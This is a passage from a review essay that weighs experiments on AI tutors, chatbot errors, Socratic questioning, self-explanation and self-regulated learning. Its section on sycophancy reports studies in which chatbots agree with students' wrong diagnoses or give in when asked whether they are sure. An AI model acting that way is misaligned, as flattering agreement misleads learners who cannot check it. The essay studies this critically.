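Real chatbots are wrong much less often. In a trial in UK classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, and found factual errors in five. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in about 7 percent of 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on statistics exams. Many were one-word slips or bad translations, but some were misleading explanations of statistical concepts.

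If an error lowers a learner's score by about 35 points on the problems it affects, and 7 percent of replies contain one that serious, the average loss would be about 2.5 points. With LearnLM's error rate, it would be close to zero. Current models make even fewer mistakes in introductory statistics. The experiment's low detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how much harm a good chatbot does in ordinary use. It is more useful as evidence about critique, because it suggests that beginners mostly don't or can't evaluate what they read.

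### A chatbot that agrees too readily

A chatbot can also mislead a student by confirming a mistake she already made. *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, by Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues, describes an experiment with older software that shows how this affects revision. Eighth-graders in the American Midwest wrote essays on the physics of roller coasters, and a program checked each essay for six key ideas. In a sample of 60 students, the program was wrong about a quarter of the time. Students revised an idea in 22 of 24 cases when the program wrongly reported it missing, but in only 15 of 67 cases when the program wrongly reported it present.

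Students knew that the program could be wrong, and it displayed its estimated accuracy next to each verdict. They still mostly did what it told them, even when this meant adding something they had already written. A student wrongly told that something is missing at least goes back to her essay, but she has no reason to look again if she is wrongly told that it is present. Dey and colleagues found no significant link between ignoring these errors and test scores, but they had complete data for only 34 students.

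Another problem with chatbots is *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied how sycophancy affects novices by asking 24 undergraduates to improve two machine-learning programs, each with four planted flaws. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot instructed to support the user's beliefs, right or wrong, and on the other with a chatbot that usually corrected them. Students first wrote down what they thought the problems were, then had 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot.

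One program, for example, was *overfitting*, meaning it had fitted its training examples so closely that it did badly on new ones. A student might think it had the opposite problem, underfitting, and ask how to fix that. The agreeable chatbot would tend to accept this diagnosis, although the usual fix for underfitting, a more complex model, would make overfitting worse.

Students scored 49 on average with the correcting chatbot and 5 with the agreeable one, on a scale where 0 is the original program's performance and 100 is that of a fully repaired one. Before and after, they also rated how confident they were that each of twelve statements about the task was true or false. Their confidence shifted towards the right answers with the correcting chatbot, mainly on points they had been wrong about, but did not shift significantly with the agreeable one. The number of statements they judged correctly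 did not differ significantly between the two chatbots.

Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot agreed with them more than the other did. They rated the two as about equally helpful and reliable. One student thought the agreeable chatbot had performed worse because the student's own questions were uninformed. Another, who had followed it through a long series of useless repairs, said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

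Bo and colleagues deliberately made the agreeable chatbot extreme and encouraged students to start with their own theories, which gave it something to agree with. Students who ask open questions would get less of this agreement. The scores measure work done with the chatbot, and students took no unaided test. With 24 students and very widely spread scores, the true gap could be much smaller than 44 points. Still, the students' failure to notice fits what Li and colleagues found with a larger group.

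Sycophancy also undermines the simplest way to check a chatbot, which is to ask whether it is sure. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) points out that when a chatbot apologises and changes its answer, a student who doesn't already know the right answer can't tell whether it has corrected a mistake or just given in.

### The circularity of checking

To judge an explanation, a student needs much of the knowledge that the explanation was supposed to give her. If she asks a chatbot about p-values because she doesn't understand them, she can't tell that the answer is wrong for the same reason. Her monitoring fails without warning, because she would need to expect a different answer to feel that something was off. Asking beginners to "think critically" about AI output may therefore do little, since they can be willing to criticise it and still find nothing to object to.

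Students' reports of chatbot errors fit this. They most often mention invented references and facts, which they can look up. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* argues that students probably mention these most because they are easy to catch, and that students miss subtler errors in complex or unfamiliar subjects, where they most need help.

Learners can catch some errors in material they haven't mastered, because checking an answer sometimes takes less knowledge than explaining it. Suppose Hanna draws two marbles from a bag of five, three of them red, and a chatbot tells her that the chance of both being red is 9/25. She can list all 20 ways to draw two marbles in order and find that both are red in 6 of them, which gives 3/10. She needs to understand that the first marble stays out of the bag, but she doesn't need the rule for multiplying probabilities. She can also test the answer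 to an equation, or run a program on a small example. A careful reader who knows little about a topic can sometimes spot a logical fallacy. Definitions and claims about causes offer fewer such tests, so for those she has to rely on a source she trusts more than the chatbot.

So critique should work best where students can test a claim for themselves or already know part of the subject. Li suggests that teachers wait to introduce chatbots until students have learned the basics, for instance until they are revising for an exam. That would make errors easier to catch, but it would also withhold explanations from beginners, who have the most to gain from them, judging by the research on worked examples. A teacher who wants beginners to read AI explanations could check them first, but then the students would get no practice in finding errors.

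## Tutors that make the student explain

Beginners often know too little to check a chatbot's explanation. They can avoid this problem by writing the explanation themselves and having the AI comment on it, since the AI makes few mistakes in introductory material. Hanna would have to write down why the second marble's denominator drops to 4, and would find out at once if her reason was wrong or incomplete.

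The laboratory research on self-explanation suggests that this should help, though perhaps no more than spending the same time on extra practice.

### An hour of calculus

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Less, Explain More*, dealt with the time problem by giving all participants an hour each. The team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, included Ken Koedinger, who helped design the Cognitive Tutors. The 92 participants were US adults recruited online who knew algebra but had taken little college mathematics. They practised limits and derivatives, had to keep trying each problem until they got it right, and could get hints after a mistake.

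The researchers randomly assigned people to three versions of the practice. One group went straight to the next problem after a correct answer. The second first had to pick the right reason for the answer from three options. The third had to write the reason in a sentence or two, which an AI graded as wrong, partly right or right, with a comment on what was missing. After two failed attempts, the software showed a model explanation.

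Chen and colleagues print a sample exchange about whether a function can be continuous at a point but not differentiable there, meaning that its graph has no break but also no single slope at that point. The student's first explanation is "Because it is what it is". The second mentions a sharp corner but leaves out that the slopes on the two sides differ. The system then shows a model explanation, and the student's third attempt repeats part of it almost word for word. Some apparent explanations in such a system may therefore be copied.

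| | No explanation | Reason from a menu | Written reason with AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29 | 35 | 28 |
| Problems finished in the hour | 58.9 | 43.8 | 16.9 |
| Test before practice | 75.2% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Test after practice | 84.6% | 81.3% | 85.2% |

The group that wrote explanations took about three and a half minutes per problem, compared with about one minute for the group that didn't, yet the two groups improved by almost the same amount. Chen and colleagues think deeper work on each problem may have made up for doing fewer problems. Another possible explanation is that the control group learned little from forty of its fifty-nine problems, because people who start at 75 percent already know most of what they are practising.

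With about 30 people per group, the test could have missed a real difference. The data are consistent with a true gap of up to roughly eight points in either direction between people who wrote explanations and people who did no explaining.

The one clear difference appeared on transfer questions that left out information needed to answer them. For example, a question might ask whether a function is differentiable at zero if it is 2*x* + 1 to the left of zero and *kx* + 1 to the right, with *k* unspecified. The two pieces meet, but the slope is 2 on one side and *k* on the other, so the right answer is "not enough information". People chose an answer and then explained it. Those who had written explanations during practice scored 11.9 percentage points higher on the explanations than those who had written none (0.44 SD, p = .030). The menu group did not differ reliably from the control group.

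This result is the most relevant to metacognition, because noticing that a question can't be answered requires monitoring what you do and don't know. But the test had only two such questions, so the average gain was less than one step on the four-step marking scale for one of them. The people who had written explanations were also not reliably better at choosing "not enough information" (9.3 points ahead, p = .183). They got better at explaining why the information was missing, but it is unclear whether they got better at noticing that it was.

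There are other reasons for caution. Chen and colleagues compared the groups on five measures of transfer, which makes it more likely that one result would be significant by chance, and the standard error they report implies a p-value nearer to .04 than .03. The AI also marked the explanations on the final test, using the same scale as in practice. Its marks agreed well with those of human graders in an earlier pilot, but only one group had just spent an hour learning how to earn high marks from the AI. More than half of the people who passed the screening question also dropped out before the end, though at similar rates in each group.

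None of the three groups read AI explanations instead of writing their own, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. It does show that AI can make it practical for tutoring software to respond to students' written explanations. Earlier software needed hundreds of handwritten rules to do this, while Chen and colleagues needed one marking scheme and a prompt.

### Correcting one's own mistake

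*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, November 2026), also from Carnegie Mellon, comes closer to comparing the two roles. It tested an AI that explains a learner's mistake against one that questions her until she corrects it herself.

The participants were 400 US adults who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem. They worked through three practice problems, each with an added complication, and got one of four kinds of feedback after each answer. One group saw only the correct equation. Another also saw a standard explanation and a diagram. A third saw all of that plus, after a mistake, two or three sentences by an AI model about their particular error. The last group chatted with the same model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was told to withhold the answer and ask *Socratic* questions, which lead the learner towards the answer in small steps. If a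 participant had not reached the right equation after six replies, the model gave it.

In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side of length *x* has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. A participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be with no gate, and the participant correctly answered 2*x* + 2*y*. When the tutor asked about the gate, the participant went back to the original equation, explaining that "we don't need that side". The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the whole side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant wrote 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

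The participant's explanation helped the tutor as well as the participant. Someone who writes *x* + 2*y* = 500 may have forgotten that a rectangle has four sides, or may think that a gate removes a whole side. The equation alone doesn't show which, so an AI's personalised explanation could easily address the wrong mistake.

| | Correct answer only | Standard explanation | Plus explanation of own error | Socratic tutor |
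|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of practice | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Harder versions of the practice problems | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
| Problem with a missing side | 66% | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| Problem combining several twists | 46% | 41% | 36% | 42% |
| "The feedback was helpful" (1–6) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| "The instruction prepared me well" (1–6) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| "The practice was frustrating" (1–6) | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

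People using the Socratic tutor corrected 131 of their 206 mistakes (64 percent). On harder versions of the practice problems, which they solved unaided right after practice, they scored nine points higher than the two groups that read explanations (0.24 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 59th). The difference was only just significant (p = .048). Asher and colleagues had predicted that the tutor would not help, which makes it less likely that they were looking for a way to present it favourably. The advantage did not extend to the other two test problems.

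Explaining the correct answer did not reliably beat showing it alone. People who got the standard explanation scored seven points higher than those who saw only the answer, which could be a real benefit that the study was too small to confirm. The personalised explanation, the kind a student gets by pasting her wrong answer into a chatbot, left people just one point ahead. Asher and colleagues suggest it may have been redundant, since people also received the standard explanation.

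The groups that got explanations, including the Socratic group, rated their feedback 0.45 SD more helpful than the answer-only group did, and they felt better prepared for the test. Learners given personalised explanations rated their feedback 4.8 out of 6, against 4.2 for those given only the answer, though the gain in test scores was close to zero. Like the rereaders and the readers of ChatGPT study guides, they took a clear text as a sign that they had learned something. The Socratic group also scored higher on the practised skills, so its higher ratings may have been partly justified.

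The tutor affected motivation more than learning. The Socratic group found the session less frustrating, less draining and more interesting than the groups that read explanations, by almost 0.4 SD in each case, although Asher and colleagues had expected people to resent the extra work. They suggest that fixing a mistake with some help gives people evidence that they can do it. Within the Socratic group, people who fixed more of their mistakes did better on the test and enjoyed the session more. This fits their explanation, but more capable people would also fix more mistakes.

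The study's main weakness is that practice time wasn't equal. The Socratic group practised for about six minutes longer, in which the others could have done two or three more problems. Asher and colleagues predict that with equal practice time the tutor would still be better for learners with large gaps in their knowledge, but they didn't test this. The calculus experiment did equalise time and found no overall advantage for the slower method. However, its participants started at 75 percent, compared with 15 percent here, and beginners who can't solve a problem may gain little from being given more of them.

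The design also can't separate the effect of the Socratic questions from the effect of a second attempt. Everyone else saw the right answer after one attempt and moved on, while the Socratic group had to try again. Software could require another attempt without AI, and Asher and colleagues note that teachers could write questions for common mistakes in advance. They paid about 12 cents per person for the AI tutor, which is little for one student but adds up across a school system.

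### Hints, ChatGPT or neither

The learners in both Carnegie Mellon experiments were adults working online for pay. Patrick Bassner and colleagues studied students in an introductory programming course at the Technical University of Munich. They tested Iris, a tutor that can see the student's code and gives hints on the university's programming exercises but withholds solutions. They compared it with both a general chatbot and no AI, as an earlier paper, *Iris* (2024), had proposed.

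Researchers randomly assigned 452 students to use the tutor Iris, ChatGPT or only ordinary web resources. The students had 90 minutes to write a program that adds up numbers by splitting the work among several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time). *Study Results*, Iris' page of evaluations of the tutor, reports results for the 275 students who remained after quality checks.

| | No AI | Iris | ChatGPT |
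|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 96 | 91 | 88 |
| Score on the exercise, with AI for two groups | 29.9% | 57.5% | 71.8% |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.09 | 3.21 | 3.13 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 2.42 | 2.82 | 2.64 |

All three groups gained about the same amount of knowledge. Contractor and Reyes, whose review includes this trial, calculate that the Iris group gained 0.07 SD less than the students without AI, and the ChatGPT group 0.01 SD less. Neither difference was statistically significant. The groups also did not differ reliably on a test of code comprehension. With about 90 students per group, a true gain or loss of 0.2 SD could have gone undetected.

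Unlike GPT Base in the Turkish experiment, ChatGPT did no measurable harm here, so there was no measurable harm for the hints to prevent. One possible reason for the difference is that the Munich students worked on one long, difficult exercise. Those without AI scored only 30 percent on it, so they may have spent much of the 90 minutes stuck, which teaches little. Another is the loss of 39 percent of the sample, which makes the remaining groups harder to compare.

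The project's interpretation goes further than its data. Students found ChatGPT easier to use and more helpful with the exercise than Iris but learned no more from it, which the project calls a "comfort trap". Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), a summary for the public, adds that the smooth progress hides "less learning", but the ChatGPT group didn't learn less than the Iris group. The claim that only Iris raises motivation is also weakly supported. Iris users reported significantly more motivation than students without AI and ChatGPT users did not, but the difference between Iris and ChatGPT could easily be chance.

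Iris did have one advantage for teachers. Its students' exercise scores were spread over the whole range, whereas ChatGPT pushed most scores towards the top. When nearly everyone completes an exercise with ChatGPT, a teacher can learn little from the scores about who needs help.

### Human tutors checking the AI's questions

Teenagers in class may react to constant questioning differently from university students or paid adults. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. Google ran it with Eedi, whose mathematics platform the schools already used. The platform offered help whenever a student got the first question on a topic wrong. Ninety-one students always got a prewritten hint about their mistake. The other 74 got a live chat, randomly assigned each time to a human tutor or Google's LearnLM.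 A human tutor could approve, edit or replace LearnLM's messages before the student saw them. LearnLM had instructions to question students until they found their own mistake.

| Correct answers after a mistake | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one further question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
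| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first two rows measure how well students did right after getting help on a topic. The last row is closest to an unaided test, because students attempted a new problem on a related topic before getting any help with it. On that measure, LearnLM was 5.5 points ahead of the human tutors, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. Its lead over the prewritten hints was about ten points and is much more certain. The trial measured no learning beyond the next topic, so we don't know whether the gain lasted.

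The results apply to LearnLM with a qualified teacher reviewing every message. The tutors approved 76.4 percent of its drafts with no more than a tiny change, such as a deleted emoji. Their most common reason for editing, in 44 percent of cases, was that the questions went on too long. One tutor said that when LearnLM asked students who had already found the answer to dig deeper, a typical reply was, "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

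That complaint may help explain why Asher's participants were less frustrated with a questioning tutor. Their tutor asked questions only while their answers were wrong, and confirmed the answer as soon as they got it right. Students who have just solved a problem have less reason to want to explain it, but the calculus experiment suggests that explaining it then can improve their reasoning about unfamiliar questions.

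Tutors also learned from the AI. One said she had previously tried to identify a student's misconception herself, whereas LearnLM drafted questions asking students why they had chosen their answer. If tutors started asking this in their own chats, the trial would understate the difference between those chats and the ones LearnLM drafted.

*StudentBench* (2026) tested AI tutors without human supervision and found that they produced gains equivalent to those from human tutors in preparation for the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. It counted differences of up to 0.25 SD as equivalent, a margin larger than the loss among the Turkish students with GPT Base.

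The LearnLM team has since run a much larger trial in Sierra Leone, which Contractor and Reyes include in their review. It analysed 1,423 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Some classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, while the others continued as usual. The classes with the tutor scored 0.26 SD higher on an unaided test, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Because the trial compared the tutor with ordinary lessons, it doesn't isolate the effect of having students do the explaining.

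### Getting round the tutor

All these designs rely on students doing what the tutor asks. *Learning-By-Explaining with Generative AI*, by Ulrich, McNaughton and colleagues, describes a homework exercise in an introductory biology course at Georgia State University that asked students to work with a ChatGPT bot to explain how energy moves through a food chain. Of the 100 students, 58 pasted the assignment into the bot, exported its replies and did nothing else. The exercise came with little guidance, and the bot had no instructions to prevent this.

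Four weeks later, the researchers had 113 students explain diffusion and osmosis with the bot, after randomly assigning each to watch one of two videos. A two-minute video covered how to write good explanations, and a five-minute one also showed how to use ChatGPT to draft and improve them. Students who saw the longer video sent more messages (6.4 against 5.1), asked about twice as many questions and wrote an average of 235 words instead of 131. They also used more causal words, such as "because", which Ulrich and colleagues take as a sign of more reasoning. But causal words rose by about half while total words rose by 80 percent, so causal words made up a smaller share of what students wrote. The researchers have not yet reported whether the explanations were better or whether exam scores improved.

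Stricter instructions to the chatbot don't solve the problem either. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) describes a programming tutor that gave only hints, and some students still tried to get complete solutions from it. Students can also stop using a tutor that refuses their requests.

That seems to be what happened with Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning platform Khan Academy. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied it for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students used it during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The tutor had instructions to coach students and not give answers. While 96 percent of students tried it at least once, the median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. According to Chalkbeat, an education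 news outlet, many students sent off-topic messages or tried to talk the tutor into giving them the answer.

Students assigned to Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD per year, about as much as other research has found for Khan Academy without AI. Few of them took part in the Socratic tutoring, so these gains provide little evidence about how well it works for students who do.

Khanmigo waited for students to ask for help, whereas Asher and colleagues' tutor started a chat after every answer and required students to complete it before the next problem. Asher and colleagues recommend that AI tutors step in this way after a mistake, because the students who most need help often don't ask for it. Oreopoulos and colleagues' experiment with practice software is consistent with this, since its most encouraging results came when the AI was part of a required routine. But paid adults in a 20-minute session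 have more reason to cooperate than a thirteen-year-old in a daily remedial class, and a student who has to chat can type "idk" until the tutor reveals the answer.

A student can also have another AI do the explaining. Asher and colleagues excluded ten people whose typing patterns suggested they had used AI to cheat, even though their pay did not depend on their answers. If Hanna's tutor asks her why the denominator falls from 5 to 4, she can paste the question into an ordinary chatbot, paste its reply back to the tutor, and get detailed feedback on the chatbot's reasoning.

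## AI prompts and training meant to support planning and reflection

The tutors in the Carnegie Mellon and Munich experiments asked students about the subject they were learning, but an AI could also ask them how they study. Before Hanna starts her probability homework, it might ask what she wants to be able to do by Thursday, and afterwards which problems went wrong and what she will try next. These are the steps of Zimmerman's cycle, and a student who practised them with a chatbot might learn to do them without it.

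If a chatbot reminds Hanna every evening to check her answers, it is doing part of her monitoring for her, and she might learn to wait for the reminder. Researchers have to see what she does once the reminders stop to find out whether she has learned to monitor her own work, and few trials have done this. Most ask students to rate their own motivation or habits, or record what students do while they still have the AI.

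### Prompts to reflect and to plan

In *Enhancing School Students' Self-Regulated Learning through Generative AI Support*, Fütterer, Bardach and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of AI prompt in a randomised trial with 371 students in grades 7 to 9. One kind asked students to reflect on how the material could be useful to them personally. For example, a student learning probability might think about card games or weather forecasts. The other kind encouraged learning strategies, such as putting a text into one's own words.

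The prompts about usefulness worked better. They helped to stabilise students' ratings of how useful the material was, which suggests that they prevented a fall rather than produced a rise. This matters for self-regulated learning because students who see no point in a topic have little reason to plan for it or persist with it. But the ratings measure a self-reported attitude. In its summary of the trial, the team mentions no gain in planning, monitoring or test scores, either while students used the AI or afterwards.

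That summary appears in a German policy paper for the Vodafone Foundation by Fütterer, Steinhäuser and colleagues (2026), *KI in der Bildung*. The paper adds that many students in the trial didn't want to use the AI for strenuous learning strategies and expected it to give them solutions. In a related school project in Baden-Württemberg, students mostly ended the conversation after a single reply. The paper attributes this to the habit of getting instant answers. Students avoided effortful study long before chatbots, so that habit may be only part of the reason.

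The policy paper compares learning to training in a gym. A chatbot that does the homework is like an exoskeleton, which lifts the weight without building any muscle. An AI tutor is like a personal trainer who picks each exercise. This builds muscle, but someone who has always had a trainer may not know how to train without one. Fütterer and colleagues therefore want AI to act as a coach that explains how to train, then gradually withdraws its help. Their trial was an early test of this idea, and they call for more randomised trials in realistic settings.

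Other small studies of such prompts also rely on students' self-reports. In *I'm Not as Good as AI* (2026), 148 students had 40 minutes to read a short text about social media and grades and write a response with the help of generative AI. Half of them also got prompts to plan, monitor and evaluate how they used it. These students reported less anxiety about learning and more confidence in their academic ability. The researchers did not compare this confidence with scores on an unaided test, so it is unclear whether it was justified. Klopukh's students also became more confident after reading a study guide, which made their predictions worse.

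Prompts to plan also take time. *Integrating Self-Regulated Learning in Generative AI Chatbots* compares two chatbots over four weeks with 38 university students learning to program in Python. One chatbot gave basic guidance, and the other also supported self-regulated learning. Students using the basic chatbot learned more in the short term, while those using the other improved their self-regulation. This is weak evidence because the study was small and did not fully randomize students, but the trade-off is plausible. Planning leaves students less time for writing code, and its benefits may appear only in a later course.

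A much larger body of work looks more encouraging. *Phase-Specific Effects of AI in Self-Regulated Learning* pooled 35 studies from 2013 to 2025 and found an average benefit of 0.51 SD from AI support, and 0.80 SD for generative AI. The benefit was especially large in Zimmerman's performance phase, when students are working on the task. AI can also do some of the regulating for students in this phase, so the average may combine what students learned with what the software did for them.

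### Compulsory hints and help on request

Support may also suit some students better than others. In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran two successive five-week randomised trials in Chinese high-school physics, with 387 students in total. They were interested in who decides when the AI helps.

In the first trial, 121 students had to use a system that chose help for them, including AI-written hints about how to approach a solution. In the second, 266 students could ask the AI for help whenever they wanted. Dai and colleagues measured physics achievement and *autonomy*, the ability to take charge of one's own learning, which overlaps with self-regulated learning. They then analysed students with different earlier results separately. The table shows the statistically significant effects they emphasise, in standard deviations.

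| Students' earlier achievement | Compulsory system | Help on request |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Physics +0.67 | Autonomy −0.38 |
| Medium | Physics −0.54 (with ordinary workbook answers) | |
| High | Self-regulated learning −0.48 | Physics +0.38 |

The weakest students gained 0.67 SD from the compulsory hints, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. The strongest students made no significant gain in physics, and their self-regulated learning fell. When students could choose, the pattern reversed. The strongest gained in physics with no loss of autonomy, while the part of autonomy closest to self-regulation fell by 0.55 SD among the lower achievers.

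A plausible explanation is that strong students already decide for themselves what to practise, and a system that decides for them takes that away. Weaker students often don't know what to ask, so they may benefit from hints they didn't request and use an open chat mainly to get answers. Given the expertise reversal effect, in which help that beginners need becomes a burden to better students, we would expect a similar result in the first trial.

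However, both trials divided their students into subgroups, which makes it easy to find patterns that aren't there. With three levels of achievement and two outcomes, a single trial involves six comparisons. If the AI had no effect on anyone and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5 percent level would be about 26 percent. With twelve comparisons, it would be 46 percent. Dai and colleagues also analysed separate parts of autonomy, which adds more comparisons.

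The subgroups are also small, with about 20 students each if the 121 students in the first trial were split evenly across three levels and two conditions. With two groups of 20, an ordinary comparison is significant only if they differ by at least about 0.64 SD. Adjusting for earlier scores can lower that threshold, but significant results from small samples still tend to exaggerate the true effect. The estimated gain of 0.67 SD is therefore probably too high, even if the hints did help.

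An effect that is significant in only one subgroup does not show that the AI affected strong and weak students differently. The two trials also used different students and different kinds of help, so compulsion may not explain the reversal. The most useful next step would be a larger trial in which researchers predict the reversal in advance.

There is another reason to interpret the fall in self-regulated learning carefully. Dai and colleagues' definition of autonomy includes students' beliefs about their freedom and their relations with teachers, which researchers can find out only by asking. Suppose Hanna, a strong student, spends five weeks with a system that picks her exercises. If asked afterward how often she plans her own practice, she may truthfully report doing so less than before. She may have planned less because there was nothing to plan, and start again when the system is gone,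 or she may have lost the habit. A questionnaire at the end of the five weeks can't distinguish between these explanations.

Fischer, a researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, and her co-authors found that AI tutors worked best for university students who knew less at the start but were better at regulating their own learning. Many low achievers know less at the start but don't regulate their learning well. Access to an AI tutor may therefore not be enough, because the students who most need its explanations may be the least able to use it well.

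### Judging one's own draft before the AI does

One way to keep students involved is to make them evaluate their own work before they see the AI's evaluation. *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, *International Journal of Educational Technology in Higher Education*, July 2026) reports a trial of this approach with 1,176 first-year students in introductory science courses at four universities.

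Ates compared four kinds of feedback on students' scientific arguments. Students wrote an argument, got feedback and revised it. For example, a student might claim that warm water killed the fish in a lake. The student would have to give evidence for the claim, explain how the evidence supports it, and address another explanation such as pollution. Graders scored the first draft and the revision on the claim, the evidence, the reasoning, and the treatment of limits or alternatives.

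| | Student judges own draft first | Comments from other students | AI critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer feedback | no | yes | no |
| Direct AI feedback | no | no | yes |
| Reflective AI feedback | yes | no | yes |
| Hybrid | yes | yes | yes |

In the reflective version, students had to write down the strengths, weaknesses and uncertainties of their draft before the AI commented on it. Hanna could then compare her own judgement with the AI's. If the AI pointed out a gap she had missed, she would learn something about her judgement as well as her draft. With direct feedback, she could make the changes without first assessing the draft herself.

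Direct AI feedback improved the revised arguments more than peer feedback did, and the hybrid version had the highest average gain, but students had help with these revisions. The more important result comes from a later task in which students applied what they had learned without AI. Both the reflective and hybrid groups did better on it than the group with direct AI feedback. The hybrid group also had the clearest advantage on a test of scientific concepts, where the reflective group's lead over direct feedback could have been due to chance.

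This trial is some of the best evidence that a design meant to support reflection leaves students better off once the AI is removed. It included an unaided transfer task, a delay, and a preregistered measure of immediate gains. But Ates randomised 48 course sections, not individual students. If 5 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between sections, the 1,176 students would provide about as much information as 540 students randomised individually. Ates used a statistical model that allows for this.

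Students in the reflective and hybrid groups had more to do, and Ates warns that their advantage may come partly from extra time and effort. The study also had no group that evaluated its own drafts without AI, so the advantage on the transfer task might come entirely from self-evaluation, with no lasting benefit from the AI critique. In a study by Singh and colleagues, students who wrote a hint before seeing GPT-4's did no better on the final test than students who never saw a GPT-4 hint.

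Ates also measured how students revised. Students in the reflective and hybrid groups made more use of feedback and regulated their revising more, and these differences statistically explained part of their later advantage. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because more motivated students may both revise more carefully and do better later.

An earlier experiment had less success with self-monitoring. Darvishi and colleagues (2024) studied peer feedback among 1,625 undergraduates in ten courses, some of whom had help from AI prompts. When the researchers removed the prompts, the quality of the feedback fell. According to Dai and colleagues, self-monitoring strategies made up for only part of that loss, and combining them with AI prompts did not produce significantly better results than the prompts alone. Adding a checklist to an AI tool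 may change little if students can do the task without really using the checklist. In Ates's reflective design, students wrote their own critique before receiving the AI's.

### Training students to reason

Schools could also leave the chatbot as it is and train the students. Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan and OpenAI's economic research team tried this in an experiment with more than 1,000 first-year undergraduates. OpenAI's announcement *Better answers, broader thinking* (August 2026) reports the results. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, so it has an interest in how people interpret them.

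Students wrote marketing recommendations for the university's merchandise store. The researchers randomly assigned them, by class period, to receive ChatGPT (GPT-4o), training in causal reasoning, both or neither. The training, which did not involve AI, used a game, examples, questions and feedback to teach students to explain why a plan might work and when it might fail. This design lets researchers estimate the effect of each treatment and see whether having both adds anything.

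Graders marked the recommendations on a five-point scale, and students with ChatGPT scored almost a point higher. Their work contained more ideas, had a clearer logic and was closer to what three experts had written. The training did not raise these marks, but a computer analysis of the texts showed that trained students explained more clearly why their ideas might work, and that their ideas were more varied and less like those of other students. Students who had both ChatGPT and the training got the higher marks and had the wider range of ideas.

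These results all come from the assignments that students handed in. OpenAI writes that the AI helped students "close an expertise gap". Their submissions did become more like the experts', but ChatGPT could have supplied much of what they had in common. OpenAI also stresses that students still had to decide what to ask and what to keep. The Turkish students with GPT Base had to make the same decisions, and they did worse than the control group on the exam. The Bocconi students took no unaided test, so we can't tell from this experiment whether ChatGPT left them better or worse at analysing a business.

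The evidence for the training is easier to interpret because two of the four groups had no access to ChatGPT, and only one of those had the training. If the trained students without ChatGPT gave better reasons in their texts, they must have thought of the reasons themselves. In the groups with ChatGPT, a sentence that questions an assumption could come from the student or the chatbot. Even the comparison without ChatGPT covers a single assignment and doesn't show whether students would still reason this way in another course.

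Teachers can also train students to use AI better. *Transforming GenAI Policy to Prompting Instruction* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 979 students in an introductory computer science course at a North American university. The lessons applied ideas from self-regulated learning to writing prompts, and taught students to ask AI for tutoring instead of solutions. The four versions ranged from a short written reminder to exercises that required much more active work. Students in every version got better at writing such prompts, and those in more active versions improved more.

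Asking for the right amount of help is a skill in self-regulated learning, but students who have it don't necessarily choose to use it with an AI. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, anyone could have asked for a hint, but most people asked for answers. Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026) point out that researchers often recommend good help-seeking as a protection against passive use, but have mostly studied overall results rather than what students do from moment to moment. Abdelghani and colleagues are now analysing the conversations of 98 German ninth-graders who used an AI tutor to prepare for a mathematics exam.

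## What the experiments show when compared

The trials so far differ in their students, tools and tests, but one way to compare them is to average their results. Deng and colleagues (2025) pooled 62 studies of ChatGPT in education and found an average benefit of 0.70 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 76th. Wang and Fan (2025) pooled 51 studies, many of them the same ones, and reported 0.87 SD, but the journal retracted their analysis in April 2026 because discrepancies had reduced the editors' confidence in its results. If these averages were right, a general-purpose chatbot would teach better than software built only for tutoring, and the exam losses in Turkey and China would be odd exceptions.

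### Objections to the large averages

In a 2025 commentary on Deng and colleagues' analysis, Weidlich and colleagues argued that a study can show that ChatGPT improved learning only if it describes precisely what students did with the tool, has a meaningful comparison group, and uses a test that measures learning. Weidlich then joined Lawson, Martella and colleagues in checking the pooled studies one by one. *Color Me Confounded* (2026) examined 63 comparisons from Deng and colleagues' analysis and 46 from Wang and Fan's. The results were similar for both sets, so the counts here are for Deng and colleagues' set.

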